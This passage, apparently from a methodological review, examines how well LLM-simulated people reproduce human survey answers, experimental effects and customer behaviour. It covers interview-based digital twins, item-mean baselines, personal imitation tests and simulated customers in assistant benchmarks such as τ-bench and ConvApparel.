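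If the published result leaked into the model's training data, the model could reproduce the direction of the effect more easily than its size. Each agent answers for one person without access to the other agents' answers, so the fact that the message raised turnout by 0.39 points doesn't help determine whether a particular 28-year-old votes. To reproduce the direction, the model only has to lean towards voting whenever friends' names appear. Leakage would therefore help most with the direction, which the simulation got right.

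Still, a model can recognise an experiment or state its result without reproducing that result in simulation. Zheng and colleagues tested models on 30 social experiments based on classic studies. The best model scored 0.847 when it had to state the direction of an effect and 0.453 when its agents had to produce the effect by interacting. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised a published experiment on climate attitudes in all 20 attempts but did not reproduce its key statistic in the main recall test. When the model simulated participants, their beliefs about what other people think moved by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 among humans.

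Leakage may explain the Facebook result, but nobody has established this. Researchers want a model to have learned from its training data that people tend to follow their friends. When an experiment is famous, though, nobody can separate this general knowledge from memory of the results. A fairer test would use an experiment whose results appeared after the model's training ended, or record the simulation's predictions before collecting any human data.

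### When doing nothing counts as a match

Intervention tests can also mislead when the real effect is small. If Shirani and Bayati's agents had ignored the social message, the simulated direct effect would have been 0.39 points too small. The effect in the actual simulation was about 3.5 points too large. With a tolerance of 1 point, the test would pass agents that ignored the message and fail the agents that responded to it.

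Shao and colleagues measured how often this happens in an archive of survey experiments, using GPT-4's predictions of the results. They counted a prediction as a match if they could show from the data that it was within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 effects. A prediction of zero would also have matched 42 of those 58. A simulation that was as noisy as GPT-4 but never responded to any treatment would be expected to match about 61 of the 156.

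GPT-4's predictions are still informative, because they had a correlation of 0.81 with the human effects. Better evidence comes from the 16 cases where GPT-4 matched the human result and a prediction of zero did not. A simulation that never responded would match only one or two of those by chance. Shao and colleagues recommend that researchers always report whether a prediction of zero would have passed. By that standard, the Facebook rerun shows that the agents respond to social pressure but gives a poor estimate of how much.

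Some researchers now run this kind of check on a simulation before using it on new questions. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares a simulated intervention with a human field experiment and also varies the number, position and source of posts in users' feeds. A match on one intervention makes the simulation more credible for similar ones, but it is uncertain how similar they must be, because a different change may depend on behaviour that the first did not test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends using such simulations to generate hypotheses and try out interventions before a field experiment, not in place of one.

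## Simulations of specific people

Some simulated agents, unlike those in Smallville, represent real people, who can answer the same questions. In a study of 1,052 Americans, simulations built from interviews and surveys matched 73% of a person's survey answers, while people repeated about 80% of their own answers two weeks later. But giving everyone the most common answer would have matched 59%. In four other datasets, simulations did worse than a program that used no information about the person.

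### Matching a group but not its members

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the demographic profiles of survey respondents and had it answer as those people. They called the results "silicon samples" and reported that these samples reproduced the distribution of human answers within demographic subgroups.

Comparing the distributions of real and simulated answers is a population-level test. It gives little evidence of person-level fidelity, which is how well a simulation matches the particular person it stands for. Suppose five people answer a question 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their respective simulations answer 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two distributions are identical, but the correlation between the simulated and real answers is zero. The first simulation is wrong by 4 and the others by 1 each, for an average error of 1.6. Predicting 3 for everybody would give a smaller average error of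 1.2.

Few studies test whether a simulation reproduces a specific person's answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of human respondents. By its criteria, 35 compared only averages, 11 compared distributions, and six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions.

### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

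Park, Zou and colleagues collected the data for such a comparison in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), and revised the study in November 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Each participant first spent about two hours talking to an AI voice interviewer. The interviewer followed a script written for an earlier project, with questions on topics from childhood to views on race, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

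The participants then filled in a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also played economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers gave Claude different kinds of information about each person and had it answer as that person. Claude never saw the answer it was predicting. The researchers dropped 27 GSS questions that closely resembled something in the interview. The table shows results for the remaining 150.

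| Basis for the prediction | GSS answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Agents given demographic details, the usual basis for silicon samples, scored only about one point higher than always choosing the most common answer, while agents given interviews scored ten points higher. The content of the interviews seems to have mattered more than the way people spoke, because a bullet-point summary did almost as well as the full transcript (68.7%). A random fifth of the transcript also did almost as well (67.1%). The researchers found that the interviews directly stated the answer to about one GSS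 question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The simulations based on interviews and surveys also relied less on the model's generic answers. For 200 participants, the researchers compared the simulations with a generic one that had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time. Those based on interviews and surveys agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

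### What became of the 85%

The 2024 version of the study reported that its simulations reproduced participants' GSS answers 85% as accurately as the participants did when they retook the survey. That figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' test-retest agreement. With the newer model, the ratio is 87% for simulations based on interviews alone and 92% for those based on interviews and surveys.

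However, this ratio makes weak predictions look good. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75%, and predictions from demographics alone score 76%. A more informative scale runs from the accuracy of guessing the most common answer up to test-retest agreement. On that scale, predictions from demographics are about 5% of the way up, those from interviews are halfway, and those from interviews and surveys combined are two thirds of the way.

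A simulation's accuracy can also exceed a person's test-retest agreement. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time, depending on their mood. Their answers on two occasions will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a simulation that always answers yes will be right 80% of the time. But some participants may have remembered their first answers, which would raise the agreement. Park and colleagues found that, on 108 of 131 comparable questions, people were more consistent over two weeks than the GSS's reliability estimates would suggest.

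The simulations were more consistent than the people they were based on. When the researchers ran the version with interviews and surveys twice for 200 participants, it repeated 95% of its answers to GSS questions, while the participants repeated 80% of theirs. On individual personality questions, the simulations repeated 91% and the participants 58%. A judge who could ask all 44 personality questions twice would expect a person to repeat about 26 answers and a simulation about 40, and could often use that difference alone to tell them apart.

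### Eight distortions in the simulated sample

Park and colleagues also compared the simulated sample as a whole with the human one, using eight distortions that earlier studies had reported.

| Distortion | Demographics only | Interviews and surveys | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages (typical error in a question's average, in standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Compressed variance (spread of answers relative to humans) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
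| Distorted distributions (Wasserstein distance, in answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Over-correlated answers (average strength of correlation between two questions) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Attitudes on one dimension (share of variance along the main axis) | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Ideological sorting (average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Inflated experimental effects (size relative to humans) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
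| Hyper-rationality (excess towards the most profitable choice, as a share of the stake) | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Adding interviews and surveys closed 46% to 64% of the gap between the simulated people and real ones on the first seven measures, but none of it on the last. The remaining errors are large enough to affect research. For example, a simulated American's opinion on one subject still predicts their opinions on others much better than a real American's does. A political scientist who used the simulations to measure polarization would therefore overestimate how neatly the country is divided.

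Even good predictions of people's answers vary less than the answers themselves. The best guess about a person is usually closer to the average than the person's actual answer, because the available evidence doesn't reveal everything that affects the answer. If the best guesses explain a share R² of the variance in people's answers, their standard deviation is √R² times that of the answers. Guesses that explain half of the variance are thus only 71% as spread out as the real answers. A simulation could restore the full spread by drawing each person's answer at random from the distribution of plausible answers for that person, but this would double its average squared error. Researchers who want both accurate forecasts of individuals and a realistic population may therefore need different outputs from the same model.

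In the five experiments, the simulations ranked the effects in roughly the right order but greatly overestimated their sizes. The correlation with the human effects was 0.92, although five studies are too few to estimate this well (the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.99). A researcher planning a new study of whether power makes people less trusting would recruit 145 people per condition based on the human effect, but only 8 based on the simulations with interviews and surveys, and with so few would probably miss the effect. A little over a third of the inflation came from the simulations' smaller spread within each condition, and the rest came from larger differences between conditions.

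"Hyper-rationality" is a slightly misleading name for the last distortion. Most of the excess comes from the public goods game, where keeping the money is more profitable for the individual. Simulations with interviews and surveys contributed 56% of their money, while people contributed 74%. But in the trust game, sending everything would have earned the most on average, and the simulations sent 52% while people sent 68%. A simpler explanation for both results is that the model defaults to an equal split. It sent and contributed exactly half when it had no information about the person, and adding interviews barely changed those amounts. GPT-4 also tended toward equal splits in the games that Mei and colleagues ran.

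### Dividing an answer into parts

Ahn and colleagues argue that much of the accuracy in studies of this kind comes from predicting how people in general answer a question. They split each person's answer into the average human answer to that question (the item mean), the person's stable deviation from that average, and noise.

Suppose people rate a proposed tax at 40 out of 100 on average. One woman gives it 70 in March and 60 in April, so her deviations from the average are 30 and 20. If her deviation would average 25 over many repetitions, 25 is the stable part and the rest is noise. If she also rates everything about 5 points higher than other people do, 5 of the 25 points reflect that habit and the other 20 reflect her view of this tax.

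Ahn and colleagues compared published simulations in four datasets with a program that always predicts the item mean, which requires no information about the person. Twin-2K-500 contains more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans, and the Megastudy tests simulations of people from the same pool on new studies. SocSci210 covers 210 social science experiments. The fourth dataset comes from the American National Election Studies (ANES) and includes the GPT-3 predictions that Argyle and colleagues made for their silicon samples. The accuracy scores run from 0 to 100, but their formulas differ, so they can be compared only within a row.

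| Dataset | Accuracy of language model | Accuracy of item mean | Variance in deviations explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Giving everyone the mean human answer to each question did better than the simulations in every comparison. The silicon samples are the clearest real case of the pattern in the five-person example. Their answers to the four ANES attitude questions were almost exactly as spread out as the human answers (a ratio of 0.99), yet they still did worse than the mean answer.

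A little algebra explains how this can happen. Take one question, and suppose that the simulation gets the average right. Let σ be the standard deviation of the human answers, k the simulation's spread relative to σ, and r the correlation between simulated and real answers. The simulation's average squared error is

σ² (1 + k² − 2kr)

and that of the item mean is σ². The simulation therefore wins only if r is greater than k/2. With a fully human spread, k is 1 and the correlation has to exceed 0.5. The figure of 10.8% for ANES corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.33. Ahn and colleagues scored absolute errors instead of squared ones, so the threshold does not apply exactly, but the same penalty for misplaced variety is at work.

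The models' predictions did reflect some differences between individuals. When the researchers randomly reassigned the Megastudy predictions to other participants, the explained variance fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. The baseline also has an advantage, because calculating an item mean requires other people's answers to that question, which a researcher with a new question would not have. A model that predicts the average without any human data could still be useful. In the Megastudy, the simulated averages had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ones and were off by 8.6 points out of 100.

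### How much of the rest is noise?

If people's deviations were mostly random, no simulation could predict them, and the low figures would not reflect a weakness in the models. Twin-2K-500 helps test this because participants answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Noise on one occasion should be unrelated to noise on the other, so the correlation between people's first and second deviations, which was 0.612, equals the stable share of the variance.

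About 61% of the variance is therefore predictable in principle, and the language model explained 5.3%. Of the 61.2 predictable percentage points, 54.8 were specific to particular questions and 6.4 reflected a general tendency to answer high or low. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered only 58% of the question-specific part, because earlier answers contain noise too.

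Giving the model more information about a person improved the simulation only slightly. In the Megastudy, the explained variance rose from 0.1% with no information to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of earlier survey answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1.

In the Megastudy, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on human answers made the spread of its answers more realistic but its simulations of individuals worse, so a researcher who checked only the spread would have chosen the worse model. The spread rose from 63% of the human level to 93%. But the question-specific signal the model recovered fell from 4.3% of the variance in deviations to 1.7%, and the error in its averages rose from 8.6 points to 20.3.

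### Do the interview results survive?

Ahn and colleagues cite the 2024 version of the interview study. The 2026 version contains the comparison they ask for, or a close equivalent. A simulated GSS answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the person's own, so the appropriate baseline is the most common answer, not the average. Simulations based on interviews and surveys beat that baseline by 13.5 points.

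The gains on the GSS evidently reflect differences between individuals, because they also appear in Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance. κ subtracts the agreement expected from how often the people and their simulations give each answer, so a simulation that gives everybody the same answer scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Park and colleagues divided the GSS questions into political attitudes, social attitudes, self-descriptions and facts. Across the four groups, κ was between 0.08 and 0.16 for simulations based on demographics, between 0.40 and 0.49 for those based on interviews with surveys, and between 0.56 and 0.63 for people's own repeated answers.

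For personality, the correlation of 0.86 between simulated and real traits overstates the simulations' accuracy. It compares five trait scores within each person, so if most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, a simulation of a typical person can raise the correlation by reproducing that pattern. When the researchers instead compared different people's scores on the same trait, the correlation for interview simulations was 0.56, compared with 0.83 by the within-person method. Simulations based on interviews and surveys still had a lower average error (0.47 points on a five-point scale) than a program that predicted the sample average for everyone (0.65 points).

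In the economic games, simulations based on both interviews and surveys were no more accurate than the sample average. Their average error was 0.29, and the sample average's was 0.28. Within each game, the correlation between simulated and real choices averaged 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's own choices two weeks apart.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because their results depend heavily on how closely the information about a person relates to the question. The interviews and GSS answers covered politics, religion, work and family, and so did the GSS questions that the model had to predict. Many of the questions in the Twin datasets come from psychological experiments, and knowing someone's demographics and personality does little to predict how they will respond to those. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern within Twin-2K-500. The model recovered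 question-specific signal equal to 13.4% of the variance in deviations on ten questions about support for policies, but 0.4% on 29 other questions, although people's answers to these were almost as stable.

Using the same Twin-2K-500 records, the language model explained 5.3% of the variance, while a simple regression trained on other participants' answers to the same question explained 15.4%. The records therefore contained useful information that the model failed to use, so missing information doesn't fully explain its errors. In the interview study, decision trees trained in a similar way on the survey answers and demographics were right 72.6% of the time, no better than Claude with interviews and surveys. The two studies may differ because Claude also had the interviews, or because it is a newer model than those behind the Twin simulations.

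The studies also seem to contradict each other on whether fine-tuning helps. Park and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers, and its GSS accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. But they trained it on the same questions they later tested. In SocSci210, a fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations for the studies in its training data and 0.7% for new ones, which suggests fine-tuning mostly helps with familiar questions. Familiarity doesn't explain everything, because a small model lightly fine-tuned on 500 of the Twin-2K-500 participants got worse at predicting the others.

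Other kinds of personal data may be less useful than interviews. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older models fill in a personality questionnaire after reading a person's Facebook posts. Reading the posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate, and neither did reading longer extracts. The models did worst with people with unusually strong or weak traits, for whom a typical answer is furthest from the truth.

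The interview study calls for some caution. Park and colleagues preregistered the interview simulations but later added the distortion measures and the combined version, which did best. Three of them have also founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, although they collected the data first.

### Friends as judges

Matching someone's survey answers is different from passing as that person in conversation, which *Who are you?* proposes to measure with a discrimination test called the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats with two players who both claim to be someone the judge knows. Normally, one is that person (the target) and the other is an impersonator. They have up to ten minutes and an assigned topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The topic is meant to keep judges from asking questions that would easily reveal the impersonator, such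 as what birthday present they gave the target last year.

*Who are you?* reports a trial in which an AI impersonated one person, the paper's lead author. The impersonator ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. Its instructions included the author's autobiography, a personality profile and notes on writing style. For each reply, the software also retrieved 50 relevant excerpts from an archive of about 434,000 messages. The judges were 20 of the author's friends, who did not know that an AI was taking part.

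| Players | Judge's choice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI and a friend, both imitating the author | AI in 7 of 10 rounds | 40–89% |
| AI and the real author | Author in 13 of 20 rounds | 43–82% |
| Two people, one of them the target (separate groups) | Target in 17 of 30 rounds | 39–73% |

None of these results can be distinguished from guessing, so they don't show whether the AI mimics the author better or worse than his friends do, or how hard it is to tell the AI from him. If judges really pick the author 65% of the time, an experiment would need about 90 independent rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from guessing, and the result would still apply only to this author and his friends.

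In the all-human rounds, the judges may have been guessing, even though all three players knew each other well. If people can't recognise a friend in a chat about an elephant, a poor impersonator would also pass. A generic chatbot given only the target's name would be a useful check, as RANDOM-PARRY was for the psychiatrists.

The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. Several thought the AI overdid the author's style, using too many emojis and opening with "Yo bruh" three times. One noticed that it let an insult pass when the author would have pushed back. Another recognised the author by a mention of New Orleans, where the two had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but did not pick up on it. Strangers would have missed most of these clues. *Who are you?* cites another test, based on one volunteer's private messages, in which imitations were far more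 convincing to strangers than to acquaintances.

### When simulated answers can replace human ones

Simulations might be useful without copying anyone perfectly if they could reduce the number of people a study has to recruit. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for simply treating simulated answers as if they were human. First, there must be no data leakage from the study's materials or similar ones. Second, errors in the simulated answers must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

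High accuracy does not guarantee the second condition. Suppose that Democrats and Republicans both give $20 to a charity on average, while their simulations give $22 and $18. The overall average is right, but the simulations show a $4 difference between the parties that does not exist. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher could rule out such errors only by already knowing how people would answer, which would make the simulation unnecessary. They consider unadjusted simulations suitable for exploring ideas and designs, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

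The alternative is to collect some human answers and use them to correct the simulated ones. Suppose that n people answer a question, and that the researcher has simulated answers for them and for N others. One estimate of the population's average answer is

λ × (average simulated answer of the N others) + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer) for the n people

The second part removes any constant bias. If the simulations are all 10 points too high, comparison with the real answers cancels the error. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the simulations count. At 0, the estimate is just the average of the n real answers.

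Removing bias does not by itself make the estimate more precise. For that, the simulations have to predict which people will answer higher or lower than others. If ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers, the largest possible reduction in the variance of the estimate is

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

A researcher who planned to survey 1,000 people but reached only 900 would need to reduce variance by 10% to make up the lost precision. This requires a correlation above 0.32 with unlimited simulated people, or at least 0.45 with 900. The simulations in the five-person example would not help here because their correlation is zero, even though their distribution is perfect.

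In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used 12 experimental comparisons from Twin-2K-500 to test whether existing simulations meet this standard, which they call statistical substitutability. In an experiment, a simulation has to predict who responds more strongly than others in the same condition, so they measured the correlation within conditions. The median was 0.03 and the highest was 0.26. For each comparison, they hid a tenth of the human answers 500 times and tried to make up the loss with simulations, but never succeeded.

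Their results also show that simulations can produce a realistic average effect without matching individual people. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects people, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for humans and 0.94 for simulations, but the correlation between people's responses and those of their simulations within conditions was 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the simulated effect was in the opposite direction to the human one.

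Wang and colleagues then tried a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, a more favourable case because knowing someone's party should help. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22. The largest reduction in variance for any model was 6.9%, assuming the best weight λ was already known.

The interview study suggests that some questions are more promising. Its simulations reached a correlation of 0.56 for personality traits, which could reduce variance by up to 31%. For the economic games, the correlation was 0.11 and the limit is about 1%. But researchers have to interview a real person for each simulated person they add. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. After that, a simulated answer cost less than one cent and a human one about 12 cents. Even if a simulated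 answer were as useful as a real one, researchers would recover the $60 only after about 550 questions per person.

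## Simulated customers for testing AI assistants

Developers use simulated customers to test and train assistants that book flights, process returns or recommend clothes. Like a wrong answer from a simulated survey respondent, a wrong reply from a simulated customer adds an error to the data, but it also changes what the assistant does next and can determine whether the assistant succeeds. In one customer service test, an assistant completed 64% of tasks with real people and up to 78% with simulated customers.

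### Why a program plays the customer

Testing an assistant that holds conversations requires someone to answer its questions and react to its mistakes, which a fixed list of questions can't do. People can play the customer, but a language model in that role can hold thousands of conversations overnight, and developers can repeat the whole test after every change. Training an assistant by trial and error takes even more conversations.

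*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known example, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a language model plays a customer with instructions, such as to return an air purifier, and chats with the assistant. The assistant can look up and change records in a mock company database and has to follow the company's rules. At the end, software checks whether the database is in the correct state and whether the assistant gave the customer the required information.

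Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that the assistant succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. An unrealistically easy simulated customer inflates pass^k more than it inflates the success rate for a single attempt. If an assistant succeeds at a task with 64% of people but 78% of simulated customers, its chance of four successes in a row is 17% with people and 37% with simulated customers.

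### How an easy customer raises the score

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time.

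The transcripts suggest why. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, one person who wanted to return an air purifier typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The assistant failed to find the account at first, the person could not identify the order, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in complete sentences, said without being asked that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while GPT-4o more often suggested another approach.

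However, the simulators that wrote most like people did not give the most accurate scores. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap between the assistant's success with people and with each simulator. Of the 16 simulators in their main comparison, GPT-4o had the smallest gap, 9.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1-point gap between different groups of people. But its writing style scored 32 out of 100 for similarity to people's, one of the lowest. Qwen3-235B had the most human style, scoring 61, but its gap was 11.7 points. The two gaps are too close to rank the models reliably, but a developer who wants an accurate score evidently can't choose a simulator by its style alone.

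A simulator can also make the test too hard. Other researchers had trained four small models to imitate users or characters, and the assistant scored lower with each of them than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because the models were bad at following the task instructions, not because they were more realistic. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

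Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the simulator could change the assistant's success rate. GPT-4o, acting as the assistant, went from 67% to 76% on the retail tasks when they replaced one version of Claude with a newer one as the customer. They also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. American participants succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated customers, and 39% on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five.

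The first gap may partly come from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of producing five failures in a row, so some of the apparently impossible tasks would have looked easier if the same simulator had tried them again. This doesn't explain why people did worse than the simulator on the moderately difficult tasks, but three tasks are too few to say much about a whole difficulty level.

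The simulator also represented some people better than others. The assistant succeeded 51% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average gap between human and simulated results was 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. A company that tested only with the simulator would not learn that its assistant served one group worse.

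Developers who study only failures with simulated customers can also spend too little time making the assistant cope with confused customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible for each failure. They blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. Most of the failures with people happened because the customer misunderstood the task or followed it only partly.

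Even with a perfect simulated customer, the benchmark's score would not match people's experience. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants thought the assistant had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures. Some may have accepted a valid solution that the benchmark didn't recognise, while others may not have noticed a mistake in the database.

### The data behind ConvApparel

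*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) combines a population-level comparison, a discrimination test and a check on how simulated customers react to an unfamiliar assistant. The team at Google collected 4,146 conversations between 897 paid participants and an AI that recommended clothes. Participants shopped for items such as shoes or coats according to their own tastes and could leave without choosing anything. Afterwards, they reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at each turn.

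The researchers sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad recommender without telling the participants. It had a weaker search system, misread keywords and interrupted with trivia, such as telling a shopper who wanted black heels for a wedding that brides in some cultures wear black shoes. On average, participants reported frustration in 16% of turns with the bad recommender and 6% with the good one.

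The researchers then built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt to act naturally, keep its messages short and leave if it became too annoyed. Before each message, the second also received the three human conversations most similar to its own. The third was fine-tuned on the human conversations. Each simulated shopper held 300 conversations with each recommender.

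### Check one: population statistics

The first check compared the simulated and human conversations on 11 measures, such as length and how often the shopper accepted a recommendation. A language model labelled what the shopper was doing in each message. For each measure, Meshi and colleagues calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares the share of human conversations at or below a cut-off, such as three turns, with the share of simulated ones. KS is the largest difference that any cut-off produces.

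A judge who uses only the best cut-off is right a fraction ½ + KS/2 of the time, by the same reasoning as for total variation distance. The table gives KS for conversations with the good recommender. The last column compares two groups of human conversations with each other.

| Measure | Prompt only | With human examples | Fine-tuned | Other humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
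| Number of words | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Turns with a question | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

A judge who only counted turns could therefore recognise the prompted simulator with about 90% accuracy. Accuracy would fall to about 81% for the fine-tuned simulator and 67% for the simulator with examples. The prompted simulator differed from people more than the simulator with examples did on 9 of the 11 measures, and more than the fine-tuned simulator did on 8.

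### Check two: a trained judge

For the second check, Meshi and colleagues trained a small Gemini model to tell human conversations from simulated ones, much as Pagan and colleagues had trained a classifier on social media replies. The model's output, called the human-likeness score, is the estimated probability that a conversation is human. Before training, the model was right 57% of the time. After training on examples from all three simulators, it was right 99% of the time on new conversations. Even a simple program that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs was right 92% of the time.

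Simulated conversations had an average human-likeness score of 0.004. All three simulators scored close to zero, so none of them passes, but the score doesn't show which is the most realistic. It also depends heavily on which simulator the judge was trained on. A judge trained on the prompted simulator gave the fine-tuned one an average score of 0.96 and recognised only 4% of its conversations as simulated. A judge trained on the fine-tuned simulator recognised all of that simulator's conversations and 96% of the prompted one's. This suggests that the fine-tuned simulator has subtler faults, and that a judge can miss them if its training examples come from a different simulator.

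### Check three: a different recommender

A simulator may imitate conversations with one assistant well and still be useless for testing another. For the third check, Meshi and colleagues gave the second and third simulators human conversations with only the good recommender, then had them shop with the bad one. They call this counterfactual validation. It resembles an intervention test, but it changes the assistant's quality.

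Both simulators became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a shorter account also titled *ConvApparel*, report that the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient, even though its instructions allowed it to leave. On 9 of the 11 measures, the fine-tuned simulator matched people's behaviour with the bad recommender more closely than the prompted one did. For accepting a recommendation, its KS was 0.02, compared with 0.20 for the prompted simulator.

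This is good evidence that human data help, but weaker evidence that the simulators learned how people react. The check compares simulated and human behaviour with the bad recommender, not how each changes from the good recommender to the bad one. If people behave similarly with both recommenders, a simulator that never reacts can also do well. The bad recommender lowered the share of people who found something they would consider buying by about 11%, which was not statistically significant. Comparing the human and simulated changes directly would be more informative.

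On 8 of 11 measures, the fine-tuned simulator trained only on data from the good recommender was closer to people's behaviour with the bad recommender than the version trained on data from both. Relevant examples should not make a simulator worse, so differences between training runs may be large enough to affect the comparison.

The frustration results also depend on a language model's ratings of the text. These ratings agreed only weakly with the frustration shoppers had reported (a rank correlation of 0.17), and human readers did no better (0.12). A simulator whose messages sound as frustrated as real shoppers' messages may therefore not reflect how frustrated those shoppers were.

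All three checks showed differences between people and every simulator, and in the first and third, simulators with human data did better than the prompted one. The checks gave different results on which kind of simulator was best. With the good recommender, the simulator with examples was closer to people than the fine-tuned one on 7 of 11 measures. When both moved to the unfamiliar bad recommender, the fine-tuned simulator was closer on 8. (The paper's text reverses both comparisons, but its tables are clear.) The trained judge's results couldn't be used to decide between them because it rejected almost everything.

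### A customer who has already decided

In τ-bench, the simulated customer ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal, so it can't lose interest. The customer in the newer *T1-Bench* (2026) also pursues a set goal, and its instructions encourage it to finish efficiently. People who play the customer in such tests have the same limitation, since someone paid to book a particular flight may write like a real traveller but will not decide against the trip.

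Simulated customers who never leave can make a bad assistant look as good as a better one. Suppose that 10% of real customers leave each time a shopping assistant asks them a question. An assistant that asks two questions keeps 81% of them, and one that asks six keeps 53%. If the simulated customers have instructions to buy a coat, both assistants keep them all. The test would not show the difference even if the simulated customers' typos, slang and message length were exactly right.

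*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with people spending their own money. The data were 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of these, 793 led to a payment. Chen removed all messages after the payment so that they could not reveal the outcome.

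At three points in each of 374 conversations, Chen gave Claude the customer's profile and the real conversation so far, and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages as 0 (resisting), 1 (exploring), 2 (engaging), 3 (considering) or 4 (deciding). The bias is the simulated score minus the real one, so a positive number means the simulated customer was keener than the real one.

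| Simulator | Bias for people who did not buy | Bias for people who bought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek | +0.43 | +0.10 |
| Claude, told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 |

Among people who did not buy, 25% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Only 22% of the real messages seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 40% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked about the price. The share of messages in the deciding stage was 4.3% for both, so the simulator did not invent extra purchases. The bias for buyers was small partly because some errors cancelled out, as the simulated share considering a purchase was also 13 points too high for them.

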